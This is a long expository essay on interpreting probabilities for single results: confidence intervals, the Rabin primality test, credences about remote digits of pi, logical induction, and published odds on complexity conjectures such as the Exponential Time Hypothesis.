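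Morey and colleagues also show that the common reading leads to a contradiction. A second rule gives an interval extending 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint between the bubbles, and this interval also contains the hatch half the time. When the bubbles are 1 metre apart, the first rule's interval lies entirely inside the second's. If both had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the places inside the longer interval but outside the shorter one would have zero probability, although nothing rules them out. With a flat prior, the longer interval has a probability of about 33% and the shorter one 11%, so those places have about 21%.

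The paper adds an example from software that psychologists use, since the bubbles may seem too artificial to matter to working scientists. The software's procedure estimates how much of the variation in an experiment's results comes from differences between the groups. In an invented experiment with three groups of ten people, it gives a 68% confidence interval from 0 to 0.01, which looks like a very precise finding that the groups hardly differ. A very slight change in the data can make the interval empty, and an empty interval cannot have a 68% probability of containing the true value. Over many experiments, 68% of the procedure's intervals still contain the true value, because the empty ones are among the 32% that miss.

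### The frequentist reply

Morey and colleagues accept that none of this contradicts Neyman. He guaranteed a success rate over many uses, and the rule between the bubbles has that rate. In 1941 he used nested intervals to show that nobody should read the rate as the probability that one particular result is correct. Statisticians who follow him are called frequentists because they reserve the word "probability" for frequencies over many repetitions. They can say that the example refutes a misunderstanding of their method.

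The submarine example makes Neyman's comparison with a casino less convincing. He observed that once the ball has stopped, its position doesn't help the bank guess how the gamblers have bet. But bubbles 9 metres apart do help the rescuers, because they show where the hatch is to within a metre.

A frequentist can improve the rule by trimming off positions that the bubbles have ruled out. This shortens the intervals that were certain to contain the hatch but leaves the unreliable ones unchanged. A more thorough remedy is to group the occasions by the distance between the bubbles. When the bubbles surface 1 metre apart, the hatch lies between them on one ninth of occasions, wherever the submarine is, so a frequentist can arrive at 1/9 without a prior. Another rule, taking the middle half of the stretch where the hatch could be, succeeds half the time at every distance. Yet Neyman proposed comparing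 intervals by how rarely they include wrong values, and by that standard this rule does worse than the trimmed one. Morey and colleagues treat that as a reason to abandon the standard when the aim is to decide what to believe.

The frequentist's better argument is that the rescuers' 11% depends on a prior, namely that they have no information about where the submarine is. If its last message gave a position exactly between the two bubbles, 11% would be far too low, and two rescuers who trusted the message to different degrees would reach different figures. Neyman's 50% is the same for everybody, but it is not an answer to the rescuers' question.

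Some commentators doubt that the dispute matters much. Replication Index's *Statistics Wars and Submarines* (2018), a blog post defending Neyman's intervals, compares it to philosophers' disputes over the definition of justice, which no new data could resolve. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary*, a 2017 response to a paper with almost the same title, suggests that some of the distinctions may make no practical difference. They are right about the stone on the balance. With a flat prior, the probability that it weighs between 48.04 and 51.96 grams is exactly 95%, and a technician with no other information can correctly say so. But suppose the stone is a calibration weight, and a reliable certificate lists it as 47 grams. The interval is then almost certainly one of the 5% that miss the true weight, and the balance's reading is off by an amount that occurs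 about once in 370 weighings.

### A test for prime numbers

A whole number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and itself divide it evenly, and composite otherwise. Many encryption systems need primes hundreds of digits long. Checking every possible divisor of such a number would take too long, so programmers generally use a test that the computer scientist Michael Rabin developed from earlier work by Gary Miller. Rabin proved in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980) that the test's error rate has an upper limit.

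One round of the test on an odd number *n*, in the simplified form that programmers now use, goes as follows:

1. Pick a whole number *b* at random from those below *n*.
2. Halve *n* − 1 until the result is odd, and call that result *m*.
3. Raise *b* to the power *m*, divide by *n*, and keep the remainder.
4. Square the remainder, divide by *n* again and keep the new remainder. Repeat until the power of *b* has reached *n* − 1.

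If *n* is prime, the last remainder must be 1, by Fermat's little theorem, and the only remainders that give 1 when squared are 1 and *n* − 1. So for a prime, either the first remainder is 1 or the remainder *n* − 1 appears before the final 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly composite, and Rabin called *b* a witness to that.

When *b* is 2 and the number tested is 561, halving 560 four times gives 35, and dividing 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰, 2²⁸⁰ and 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves remainders of 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The last remainder is 1, as Fermat's theorem requires of a prime. But if 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1. The square of 67 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime, and it factors as 3 × 11 × 17.

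A composite number can pass a round if the random choice is unlucky. With *b* = 18, the number 49 passes at once, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 1. Six of the 48 possible choices let 49 pass, and the other 42 are witnesses. Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the choices are witnesses. For a number with several different prime factors, this is roughly because the remainders follow a separate course for each factor, and the number passes only if those courses coincide.

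A composite number therefore passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4. Each round uses a new random *b*, so the probability that it passes *k* rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for ten rounds. Prime numbers always pass. Only the choice of *b* is random, so the limit applies to each composite number separately, and Rabin did not have to assume anything about where the numbers come from.

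### From the error rate to the number

Rabin discussed a test of 50 rounds, whose error rate is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. He warned readers not to conclude that a number which passes is prime with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, an interpretation he called "nonsensical since n is either prime or not." The limit means that one should expect no more than one mistake in 2¹⁰⁰ uses of the test.

He was right to warn them, but he gave the same reason Toulson later gave about the fire. A better reason is that the limit applies to the probability that a number passes if it is composite, while the user wants the probability that it is composite if it has passed. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, pointed out that the second probability also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested.

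Encryption software often looks for a prime by choosing random odd numbers with 1024 binary digits until one passes a primality test. About one in 355 of these numbers is prime, so 355 million of them would include about a million primes and 354 million composites. All the primes pass ten rounds of the test, and at most about 338 of the composites (one in 4¹⁰) would be expected to pass. So among the numbers that pass, at most about 3.4 in 10,000 are composite. This is still a small probability, but it is about 350 times as large as 4⁻¹⁰.

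With fewer rounds the difference is dramatic:

| Rounds passed | Probability that a composite passes, at most | Probability that a number which passed is composite, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 3 billion |

If every composite number passed a round a quarter of the time, a random number that had passed one round would still almost certainly be composite. But most composite numbers pass far less often. Rabin reported that the first or second choice of *b* had always exposed a composite number. Beauchemin and colleagues used a result by Paul Erdős and Carl Pomerance to show that for large enough random numbers, the probability of a mistake after *k* rounds is below 4⁻ᵏ. The popular belief is therefore true of such numbers, but the usual argument for it is fallacious because it relies only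 on the limit of 1/4. The belief is true because most composites pass at a rate far below that limit.

If somebody hands you an odd number without telling you how it was chosen, and it passes *k* rounds of the test, Beauchemin and colleagues reject the claim that it is prime with probability 1 − 4⁻ᵏ, again because it is either prime or not. They also reject the more careful claim that people who call such numbers prime will be wrong at most once in 4ᵏ times, because if the person handing over the numbers chooses only composites, everyone who calls one of them prime will be wrong. At most, they allow you to say that you believe the number is prime, and that if you are wrong, you have seen an event whose probability was at most 4⁻ᵏ. Bowley had said much the same about confidence intervals in 1934, and he complained that it was not enough.

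Kenny Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, completes the reasoning with credences. It is controversial whether a rational person can have a credence between 0 and 1 in a claim of pure arithmetic, but if so, the test provides a way to revise it. Each round that the number passes divides the odds against its being prime by at least four. People who disagree about the starting odds will therefore soon agree about the conclusion. Someone whose starting odds against primality are a million times yours needs only about ten more rounds to reach your odds.

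Easwaran also objects that mathematicians sometimes call a number that has passed the test "a probable prime", as if this were a kind of number. He says that having passed a test is no more a mathematical property than having been written in red ink. The correct description is that the number is probably prime, which is a statement about the evidence.

### Can such a test replace a proof?

Rabin wrote that passing his test is "no proof that n is actually prime." Mathematicians generally agree, and the list of the largest known primes includes only numbers with a deductive proof of primality. The philosopher Don Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for a good reason for this policy and found none.

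Fallis finds no good reason for mathematicians to accept proofs but reject probabilistic tests such as Rabin's. The total risk of a wrong answer can be smaller with the test than with a proof. Dividing a large number by every candidate up to its square root counts as a proof, but it requires an enormous number of calculations, and a person or machine may make a mistake in any of them. Rabin's test requires far fewer, and extra rounds can make the risk of an unlucky choice as small as one likes. Fallis points out that mistakes in proofs can also take a long time to find. It took eleven years to discover the error in a supposed proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians also accept proofs that don't explain why a claim is true, such as a long list of failed divisions. Fallis concedes that rejecting the tests would make sense if mathematicians especially disliked being wrong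 through bad luck, but he sees no reason why they should mind bad luck more than carelessness. In a mailing list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he said he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish claims confirmed in this way.

Easwaran answers that a proof can convince a reader who doesn't trust its author. An expert can check each step of a deductive proof and needs nothing else to be convinced. Easwaran calls this property transferability. If an author publishes the values of *b* used in Rabin's test, together with all the calculations, a reader can check the calculations but not whether the author chose the values at random. An author who wanted to pass off 49 as prime could publish four rounds with the values 18, 19, 30 and 31, and every calculation would be correct. Agreeing in advance on a standard list of values would not fully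 solve the problem, because an author who is free to choose the number could look for a composite number that passes the test with every value on the list. Readers can run the test again with their own random choices, but in Easwaran's view this gives them new evidence, as when a scientist repeats an experiment.

Not all philosophers were persuaded. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that arguments of this kind are transferable on any suitable definition. Fallis admitted in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that he had considered only what individual mathematicians want and had neglected what they need as a community, but he still thought that transferability could not explain a complete ban on such arguments. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, finds Easwaran's requirement plausible but also notes that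 mathematicians accept some proofs containing real mistakes that other experts can repair.

*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022) offers a different reason for the ban, based on lotteries. Many philosophers deny that you can know your ticket has lost merely because the odds against it were a million to one. If they are right, high probability alone may not be enough for knowledge in mathematics either. Easwaran had already noted that the lottery odds are the same whether your ticket has won or lost, whereas a composite number would very probably have failed the test. In this respect the test is more like the honest witness who read the name on the bus than like the defendant's 80% share of the buses.

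Easwaran gives the most persuasive defence of the mathematicians' policy, but his argument is about what journals should publish. He and Fallis both think that someone who has run enough rounds of the test should be very confident that the number is prime, so neither supports the view that a mathematical claim cannot be probable. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians should keep requiring transferability, since other sciences manage without it.

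### One result in many classes

Easwaran's reader doesn't know whether the published test belongs to the class in which the author chose the values of *b* at random or the class in which the author searched for values that work. A composite number would pass ten rounds less than once in a million times in the first class, and every time in the second. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century.

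Even when everyone is honest, one result can belong to several classes with different error rates. Half of all the intervals that the bubble rule produces contain the hatch. An interval between two bubbles 1 metre apart is one of these, but only a ninth of the intervals of that length contain the hatch. A composite number passes one round of Rabin's test at most a quarter of the time, but the exact rate depends on the number. The number 49 passes one round in eight, and 79,003 passes almost one in four. Every odd number passes with the two trivial choices, 1 and *n* − 1, and if the programmer leaves these out, 15,015 never passes. In ordinary research, the most common confidence interval for an average, which uses a formula called Student's *t*, contains the true value more often when it is wide than when it is narrow. A researcher who obtains an unusually narrow 95% interval therefore has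 a reason to trust it less than 95%.

Reichenbach sensibly recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which favours 1/9 over 1/2 for the bubbles. But each further fact about a case narrows the class, until it contains only the case itself. The proportion of true results is then 1 or 0, the same values that Neyman's definition and the objector to "83%" give. A class of one is therefore no use to anyone who doesn't already know whether the result is true.

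Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictory figures. Neyman's is never to give a single result a probability. The other is to use everything observed about the case, as the rescuers did when they measured the distance between the bubbles. This requires a prior, and the choice of prior can raise the same problem. The odds of 354 to 1 are calculated as if the number were drawn at random from all odd numbers of its length. Easwaran points out that looking at the last digit changes such odds. If it is a 5, the number is certainly composite, and if it isn't, the odds fall to about 283 to 1. If the number came from a stranger who may have been trying to deceive you, the proportion of primes among numbers of that length is a poor guide to the odds.

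## A remote digit of pi: degrees of belief in what can be calculated

Rabin's test has an error rate because the program chooses some of its numbers at random, but nothing in the calculation of pi is random. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and whether the googolth decimal digit of pi is even depends only on the definition of pi. Nobody knows the answer. People have calculated hundreds of trillions of digits, but a googol is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method would reach that digit on any computer people could build.

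Someone who has to give a probability that a remote digit of pi is even will usually say 50%, and there is some evidence for this. Of the first 100 decimal digits, 51 are even, and in the first million the proportion is just under half. But the definition of pi already determines the answer, so a person who could work out all its consequences would not need the evidence.

If the only possibilities are "even" and "odd", giving each a probability of 0.5 obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms. A conflict arises when the same person also has credences about arithmetic. Suppose the digit is in fact even. The rules of arithmetic and the definition of pi then logically imply that it is even. When one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, because it holds in every possibility in which the first holds. So anyone who is certain of arithmetic must also be certain that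 the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the same reasoning gives "even" a probability of 0. A coherent reasoner who is certain of arithmetic must therefore already have a credence of 1 or 0, not 0.5.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley give an example of this. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation philosophers call logical omniscience.

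### A ticket that cannot win

Suppose you haven't looked up the 98,765th digit of pi, which an ordinary computer can find in moments. In de Finetti's test, you would pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is even, and you would sell one at the same price. A bookmaker has calculated the digit. If it is odd, the bookmaker sells you the ticket, which pays nothing. If it is even, the bookmaker buys the ticket from you and collects £1. You lose 50p either way, and no logically possible course of events would have prevented it. A bookmaker can therefore inflict a sure loss by knowing just one logical fact that you don't. The philosopher Ellery Eells drew attention to this weakness in the test, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

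An obvious reply is that the bookmaker has inside information. A spectator who has peeked under the cup can also take money from the players, but nobody concludes that the players were irrational to give "below six" a probability of 5/6.

De Finetti's definition separates the two cases, because a losing ticket on the die might have won, whereas the digit could not have been different. But you can't use this distinction when you decide what to pay. As far as you can tell, the digit may be even or odd, and you can rule one out only by doing the calculation. The person who paid 80p for a ticket on "below six" and 30p for one on "six" could have discovered the sure loss by adding up the prices, but you can't find out which side of the bet loses by examining your own price of 50p.

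The reply is therefore sound for the googolth digit, where no bookmaker could have done the calculation. It is weaker for the 98,765th, where the bookmaker has no data that you lack, only a result that you could get for yourself. Someone who staked £1,000 without getting it would be careless. Without a limit, the reply would also excuse the person who paid 80p and 30p, who could say that they hadn't done the addition. The defender of 50% needs a principle on which it is a fault not to add two prices but not a fault not to calculate a googol digits.

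### Savage's question

In 1967 the American statistician L. J. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of credence, put the problem in its best-known form. A person who had to bet money on a remote digit of pi could comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

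If you can buy or sell the ticket at 50p, knowing the digit guarantees you a gain of 50p, so it is worth spending up to 50p on the calculation. This is sensible advice, but it treats both answers as open. The strict theory requires your credence to be 1 or 0 already, so the calculation can't teach you anything and is worth nothing. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, a set of conference slides, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) describe Savage's challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can "learn from mere thinking and/or computing".

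In the same year as Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker axioms for limited reasoners. He replaced logical possibility with a personal kind, in which a claim is possible for you unless you know that it is false. If you don't know the digit, "even" and "odd" are both possible, and you may give each 50%. But you know that exactly one is true, so you may not give each 60%. This is the principle the last example needed, because the buyer of the two tickets knew that exactly one would pay.

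Hacking's proposal also has drawbacks. He accepted that people can know one claim, know that it implies another, and still not know the second, because they have never drawn the inference. His axioms allow this, however short the inference. Garrabrant and colleagues also object that a rule which applies only once somebody has proved an implication leaves open what credences to have while people merely suspect it. Someone who is 97% confident, for no reason, that the digit is even satisfies Hacking's axioms as well as someone who is 50% confident.

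I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked as a wartime codebreaker, had raised the difficulty in 1950. He came to hold that some probabilities change through thinking alone. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes receives no new information about the board, but may start by thinking that White will probably win and end by thinking the opposite. This is plainly how people behave. What Good gave up was the standard account of why credences change. In that account, a person who learns *E* moves from the old credence in *H* to

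P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*)

If *E* is a result of calculation, P(*E*) was 1 from the start, so P(*H* and *E*) equals P(*H*) and learning *E* does not change the probability of *H*. Good therefore needs a further rule for how far a given piece of thinking should shift his probabilities.

The same gap appears in physics. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. The difference was already known, so Einstein's discovery was that his theory implied it. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known that as soon as somebody stated the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that solving the problem of logical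 omniscience would help with it.

Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss another device of Good's, the "statistician's stooge", an assistant who keeps part of the information from the statistician. Here the stooge would ask about "a certain digit" without mentioning pi. The statistician could then coherently say 50%, because a digit from an unnamed source might be even or odd. But they classify this as a failure of total evidence, the principle that you should use everything you know, which here includes the fact that the digit belongs to pi.

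Haim Gaifman, a logician and philosopher at Columbia University, limited which deductions count. In a 2004 paper he assigned probabilities to a restricted set of sentences and required coherence only for the logical connections within that set. If the set contains "the digit is even", "the digit is odd" and "exactly one of these is true", a credence of 50% in each of the first two is coherent. If it also contained every step of the calculation, only 100% and 0% would be coherent. This explains why 50% seems both permissible and forbidden, but it makes the credence depend on the choice of set. Two people who disagree about which sentences belong in the set may give different probabilities without either being mistaken, and a new sentence in the conversation can force a change in an earlier probability. Such proposals also relax the ordinary rule that if two claims have probabilities, so do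 their combinations.

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that 50% is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. In 1999 they had proposed measuring incoherence by the sure loss relative to the amount at stake, and in their slides they recommend this measure as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. There are several ways to count the stake. If we divide by the ticket's £1, a credence of 50% in "even" has an incoherence of 0.5, since a bookmaker who knows the digit can take 50p. A credence of 90% has an incoherence of 0.1 if the digit is even and 0.9 if it is odd. Calculation can then count as progress, because a person who moves from 50% towards the right answer becomes steadily less incoherent.

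A lucky guess also counts as progress on this measure. Someone who puts 99% on "even" for no reason, and happens to be right, is less incoherent than everybody who said 50%. One could choose the credence that minimizes incoherence in the worse of the two cases, which for "even" is 50%. But on this simple way of counting, the same rule also gives 50% for "the googolth digit is a 7", where 10% is more sensible. The measure can describe how imperfect a person's reasonable credences are, but it doesn't show which credences are reasonable.

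### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* offers a test that does favour 50%, at least for long sequences of digits. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument but restricted the bookmakers. De Finetti's bookmaker could use any logical fact, whereas theirs is a computer program that must work fast and make money indefinitely.

In an imaginary stock market, each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner publishes prices, and a price of 50 cents for "the googolth digit is even" represents a credence of 50%. A slow theorem-prover also publishes results. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences before the theorem-prover reaches them.

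A trader is a program that takes the prices so far and issues orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, no price would be stable for a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", because traders would all buy when the price was below 50 cents and sell when it wasn't.

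A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the theorem-prover publishes the sentence. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever.

A trader can also make money before anyone knows which shares will pay. If "even" and "odd" cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is worth exactly $1 once the theorem-prover has established that one of the two must be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

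A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can be one. Their program considers more and more trading programs, combines their orders into a single large trader's, and looks each day for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. They designed it to satisfy only two of the properties that earlier writers had wanted: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten other properties on their list follow from these two, including several that Savage, Good and Hacking had asked for.

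This criterion allows a logical inductor to lose to the bookmaker who has calculated one digit. A trader with the googolth digit built in can take 50 cents from it, perhaps more than once, but not for ever, because the price must eventually move to the right answer. A logical inductor's price for any claim about a digit of pi converges to $1 or $0, so with unlimited time its credence would match the truth value, as step 3 of the argument about the die requires. This doesn't settle what the price should be in the meantime.

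The paper considers a sequence of claims about the digits of pi at positions given by the fast-growing Ackermann function. In the function's usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number too long for anyone to write out. Each claim is easy to state, but nearly all are infeasible to check. The paper assumes that the digits are hard to predict, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these positions at which the proportion of 7s differs from one in ten. Under this assumption, it proves that the price on day *n* of the *n*th claim "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. With the corresponding assumption for even digits, the price of "this digit is even" approaches 50 cents.

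The proof is a betting argument. If the price of "even" kept falling below 45 cents, a trader could buy a share each time. By assumption, about half of these shares would be worth $1, so the trader would gain at least 5 cents a share on average. To limit its risk, it would wait for the theorem-prover to settle its earlier purchases before buying more. Its profits would then grow without limit, which cannot happen with a logical inductor.

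This is a better argument for 50% than the count of even digits alone. As with the bubbles over the submarine, a proportion is a poor guide to one case if a narrower class that includes the case has a different proportion. The assumption here is that no efficient search would find such a class. That gives anyone who accepts it a reason to stay at 50%. Someone who rejects it should be able to say which digits are more often even.

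Like Neyman's argument about intervals, the argument for logical induction is still about endless sequences. The criterion allows any finite number of bad prices, since no trader can gain without limit from them. A logical inductor could price "the googolth digit is even" at 99 cents for a million years and still satisfy the criterion. The googolth digit gets its 50% only because it belongs to a large family of digits that people cannot tell apart and so must treat alike.

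Even within a family, correct credences need not match the share of sentences that turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in groups of one, ten, a hundred and so on. All the sentences in a group are true if a particular remote digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 50%, even though the sentences in a group of a billion are either all true or all false.

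No one can use the algorithm to obtain a credence in practice. The paper describes it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds patterns by going through every possible efficient trading program, and a user cannot direct it to work on one question, such as a single digit. We therefore still lack the theory Savage asked for, which would allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. There is also no general way to find out how long to wait. If a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1, people could use it to decide which sentences are provable. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this.

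### Evidence without proof

All these proposals let people be confident of mathematical claims that nobody has proved. But Paul Blain Levy, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, argues in *The price of mathematical scepticism* (2022) that "inductive evidence, however strong, is not sufficient grounds for belief." By inductive evidence he means cases already checked, not the method of proof called mathematical induction. He accepts only a proof, a reliable intuition or a combination of the two as grounds for believing a mathematical claim.

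Levy's test case is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. By the beginning of 2022, computers had confirmed it for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. He declines to believe even that the first unchecked even number is the sum of two primes, because it "might be false for all we know". He likewise declines to believe that a theory is free of contradictions just because clever people have used it for years without finding any. Clever people also failed for centuries to refute the denial of Fermat's Last Theorem, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

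The rule is a premise of Levy's paper, whose main argument is about the foundations of set theory, and he says that readers may dispute it. He can point out in its favour that mathematicians do not cite a conjecture as a theorem until somebody has proved it, however confident they are of it. A proof also shows that a claim holds in every case, whereas the numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ are a vanishingly small part of all numbers.

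That last reason has little force for the single unchecked number. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to write it as a sum of two smaller numbers, and about one in 43 numbers of that size is prime. If primes were scattered roughly at random, both halves of the sum would be prime in about a quadrillion of those ways, and the conjecture requires only one. This is not a proof, because primes are not random. But someone selling penny tickets that pay £1 if the number fails would know that the expected payout is almost nothing. Levy also sets aside the objection that people accept a long proof partly because a colleague or a computer has checked it, which is itself inductive evidence. Fallis's comparison of proofs with primality tests suggests that this objection is serious.

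Levy's rule is easier to accept if "belief" has its usual meaning in his paper, the kind of acceptance that lets a mathematician assert a claim outright. He uses "doubt" to mean only the absence of belief. One of his examples is the claim that Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes. There is no evidence either way, so believing it would be arbitrary. Believing that the googolth digit of pi is even would be arbitrary too, and a credence of 50% is a natural way to express that kind of doubt. If Levy's rule also applied to credences, it would forbid people to learn anything from the digits they have counted, including that about a tenth of them are 7s.

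Other philosophers think that mathematics needs credences of its own. Corfield (2001) argues that some forms of Bayesianism, the view that scientific reasoning consists in revising credences, can be made to work for mathematics. He considers one argument that Bayesianism can't give a complete picture of scientific inference unless it works for mathematics, and another that Bayesians should adopt a form that does. Many Bayesians will then have to give up the principle that people should be equally confident of logically equivalent sentences, since "the digit is even" may be equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2".

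Logical inductors fall between Levy's position and that of someone who is content with examples. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances of the claim, approaching all of them. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no program can meet this condition while also keeping its credences consistent and avoiding extreme ones where there is no proof. Logical inductors do not meet Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable from the axioms in use, its price would settle below $1 however many even numbers had passed the test, though it might still settle very high.

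How high a probability to assign is partly a matter of judgement. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted in the 1990s that his colleagues would publish "semi-rigorous" results, with a stated probability in place of an expensive complete proof. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, uses probability theory and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven statements, and observes that semi-rigorous results would be inherently subjective. Readers would need to ask whose probability was being stated, which they don't need to ask about a proof.

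### Is there a digit to be right about?

Everyone discussed so far agrees that the googolth digit is already even or odd, but some philosophers of mathematics doubt this. If they are right, the argument for 1 or 0 fails at its first step, which assumes that the matter is fixed.

Fewer of them doubt it than one might expect. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett held, in an early paper that Levy quotes, that people may call a statement true or false only if they could, in a finite time, become justified in asserting or denying it. A routine calculation would produce a googol digits of pi in a finite time, so a statement about the remote digit meets this condition. A statement about Cleopatra's grapes does not, because the evidence has gone. On this view the remote digit is settled but some past events are not, and the judges in *Nulty* did not have that in mind.

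Ultrafinitists go further and doubt that there is any fact about numbers so large that nobody could ever count or calculate that far. The usual answer is that somebody could calculate the digit "in principle". Levy, who is not an ultrafinitist, points out that this answer begs the question because it assumes the existence of the numbers that ultrafinitists doubt.

It is hard to establish where such a person would draw the line. Levy repeats a story by the logician Harvey Friedman, who once asked the ultrafinitist Alexander Esenin-Volpin whether 2¹ was real. Esenin-Volpin said yes at once. He said yes to 2² after a slight delay and to 2³ after a longer one. Friedman soon saw that he would not get very far with these questions. Reaching a googol, which is about 2³³², would take about 332 of them.

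Levy cites an example of Gaifman's against the idea that a fact must be possible to find out. Someone tosses a coin, doesn't notice how it lands, then picks it up and tosses it again. Nobody will ever know the result of the first toss, but hardly anyone doubts that it had one. The example is persuasive about coins, but an ultrafinitist can answer that the first toss actually took place, whereas nobody has calculated the digit or ever will.

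Ultrafinitism doesn't support a credence of 1 or 0 in "even", but it does raise a problem for 50%. If the digit is neither even nor odd, neither a ticket on "even" nor one on "odd" will ever pay out, so the two together are not worth £1. The solution is to make the bet conditional, as de Finetti did with other bets that might never be settled, and refund everyone if nobody ever calculates the digit. Ultrafinitists and their opponents could then trade either ticket at 50p, though they would disagree about whether the digit was already even or odd.

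## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: numerical opinions about a conjecture that was false

Researchers sometimes settle an open conjecture while the people who gave odds on it are still at work, whereas nobody will ever learn whether the googolth digit of pi is even. In 2018 the theoretical computer scientist Ryan Williams published his probabilities for some of the main unsolved problems in his field, including 70% for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved the hypothesis false.

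### Switches and rules

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Xu Yue (2026) explains it using switches and rules in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a news report for *China Science Daily*. Each rule lists a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. The puzzle is to determine whether the switches can be set so that every rule is satisfied.

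Trying every combination always gives the answer, but each extra switch doubles the number of combinations. Ten switches have 1,024, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Seto lists forty years of shortcuts in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. In 1979 the best method that made no random choices multiplied the work by about 1.84 for each extra switch, and by 2018 the factor for such methods was down to 1.328. Methods that make random choices had already reached 1.307 in 2011. For 100 switches, a factor of 1.328 reduces the work from about 10³⁰ steps to about 2 trillion. But every method on the list still multiplies the work by a fixed factor for each extra switch.

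In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this. They hypothesized that, for some number *c* greater than 0, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. The factor for each switch, 2^*c*, might be only 1.0001, but it must be greater than 1.

A strong version of the hypothesis covers puzzles whose rules name more than three switches. If it is true, the smallest achievable factor approaches 2 as the rules get longer, so no method does much better than trying every combination when the rules are long. The strong version implies the ordinary one, which implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

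### The odds

Williams's paper, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, contains a table of such claims, which Seto reproduces. Five of its entries are shown here with what was known by early November 2026:

| Claim | Williams's probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 70% | False |
| Strong version | 25% | False |
| Nondeterministic strong version | 15% | False |
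| L ≠ RL | 5% | False |

The nondeterministic version is the conjecture that when no setting of the switches works, even checking a proof of that fact can take almost as long as trying every combination. L ≠ RL is the conjecture that random choices let computations with very little memory solve more problems.

In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams warned that his figures were "nothing too rigorous" and that the order of the problems mattered more. The strong version of the hypothesis implies the ordinary one, which implies P ≠ NP, and a claim cannot be more probable than something it implies. His order is consistent with this, since he gave the strong version the lowest probability of the three and P ≠ NP the highest.

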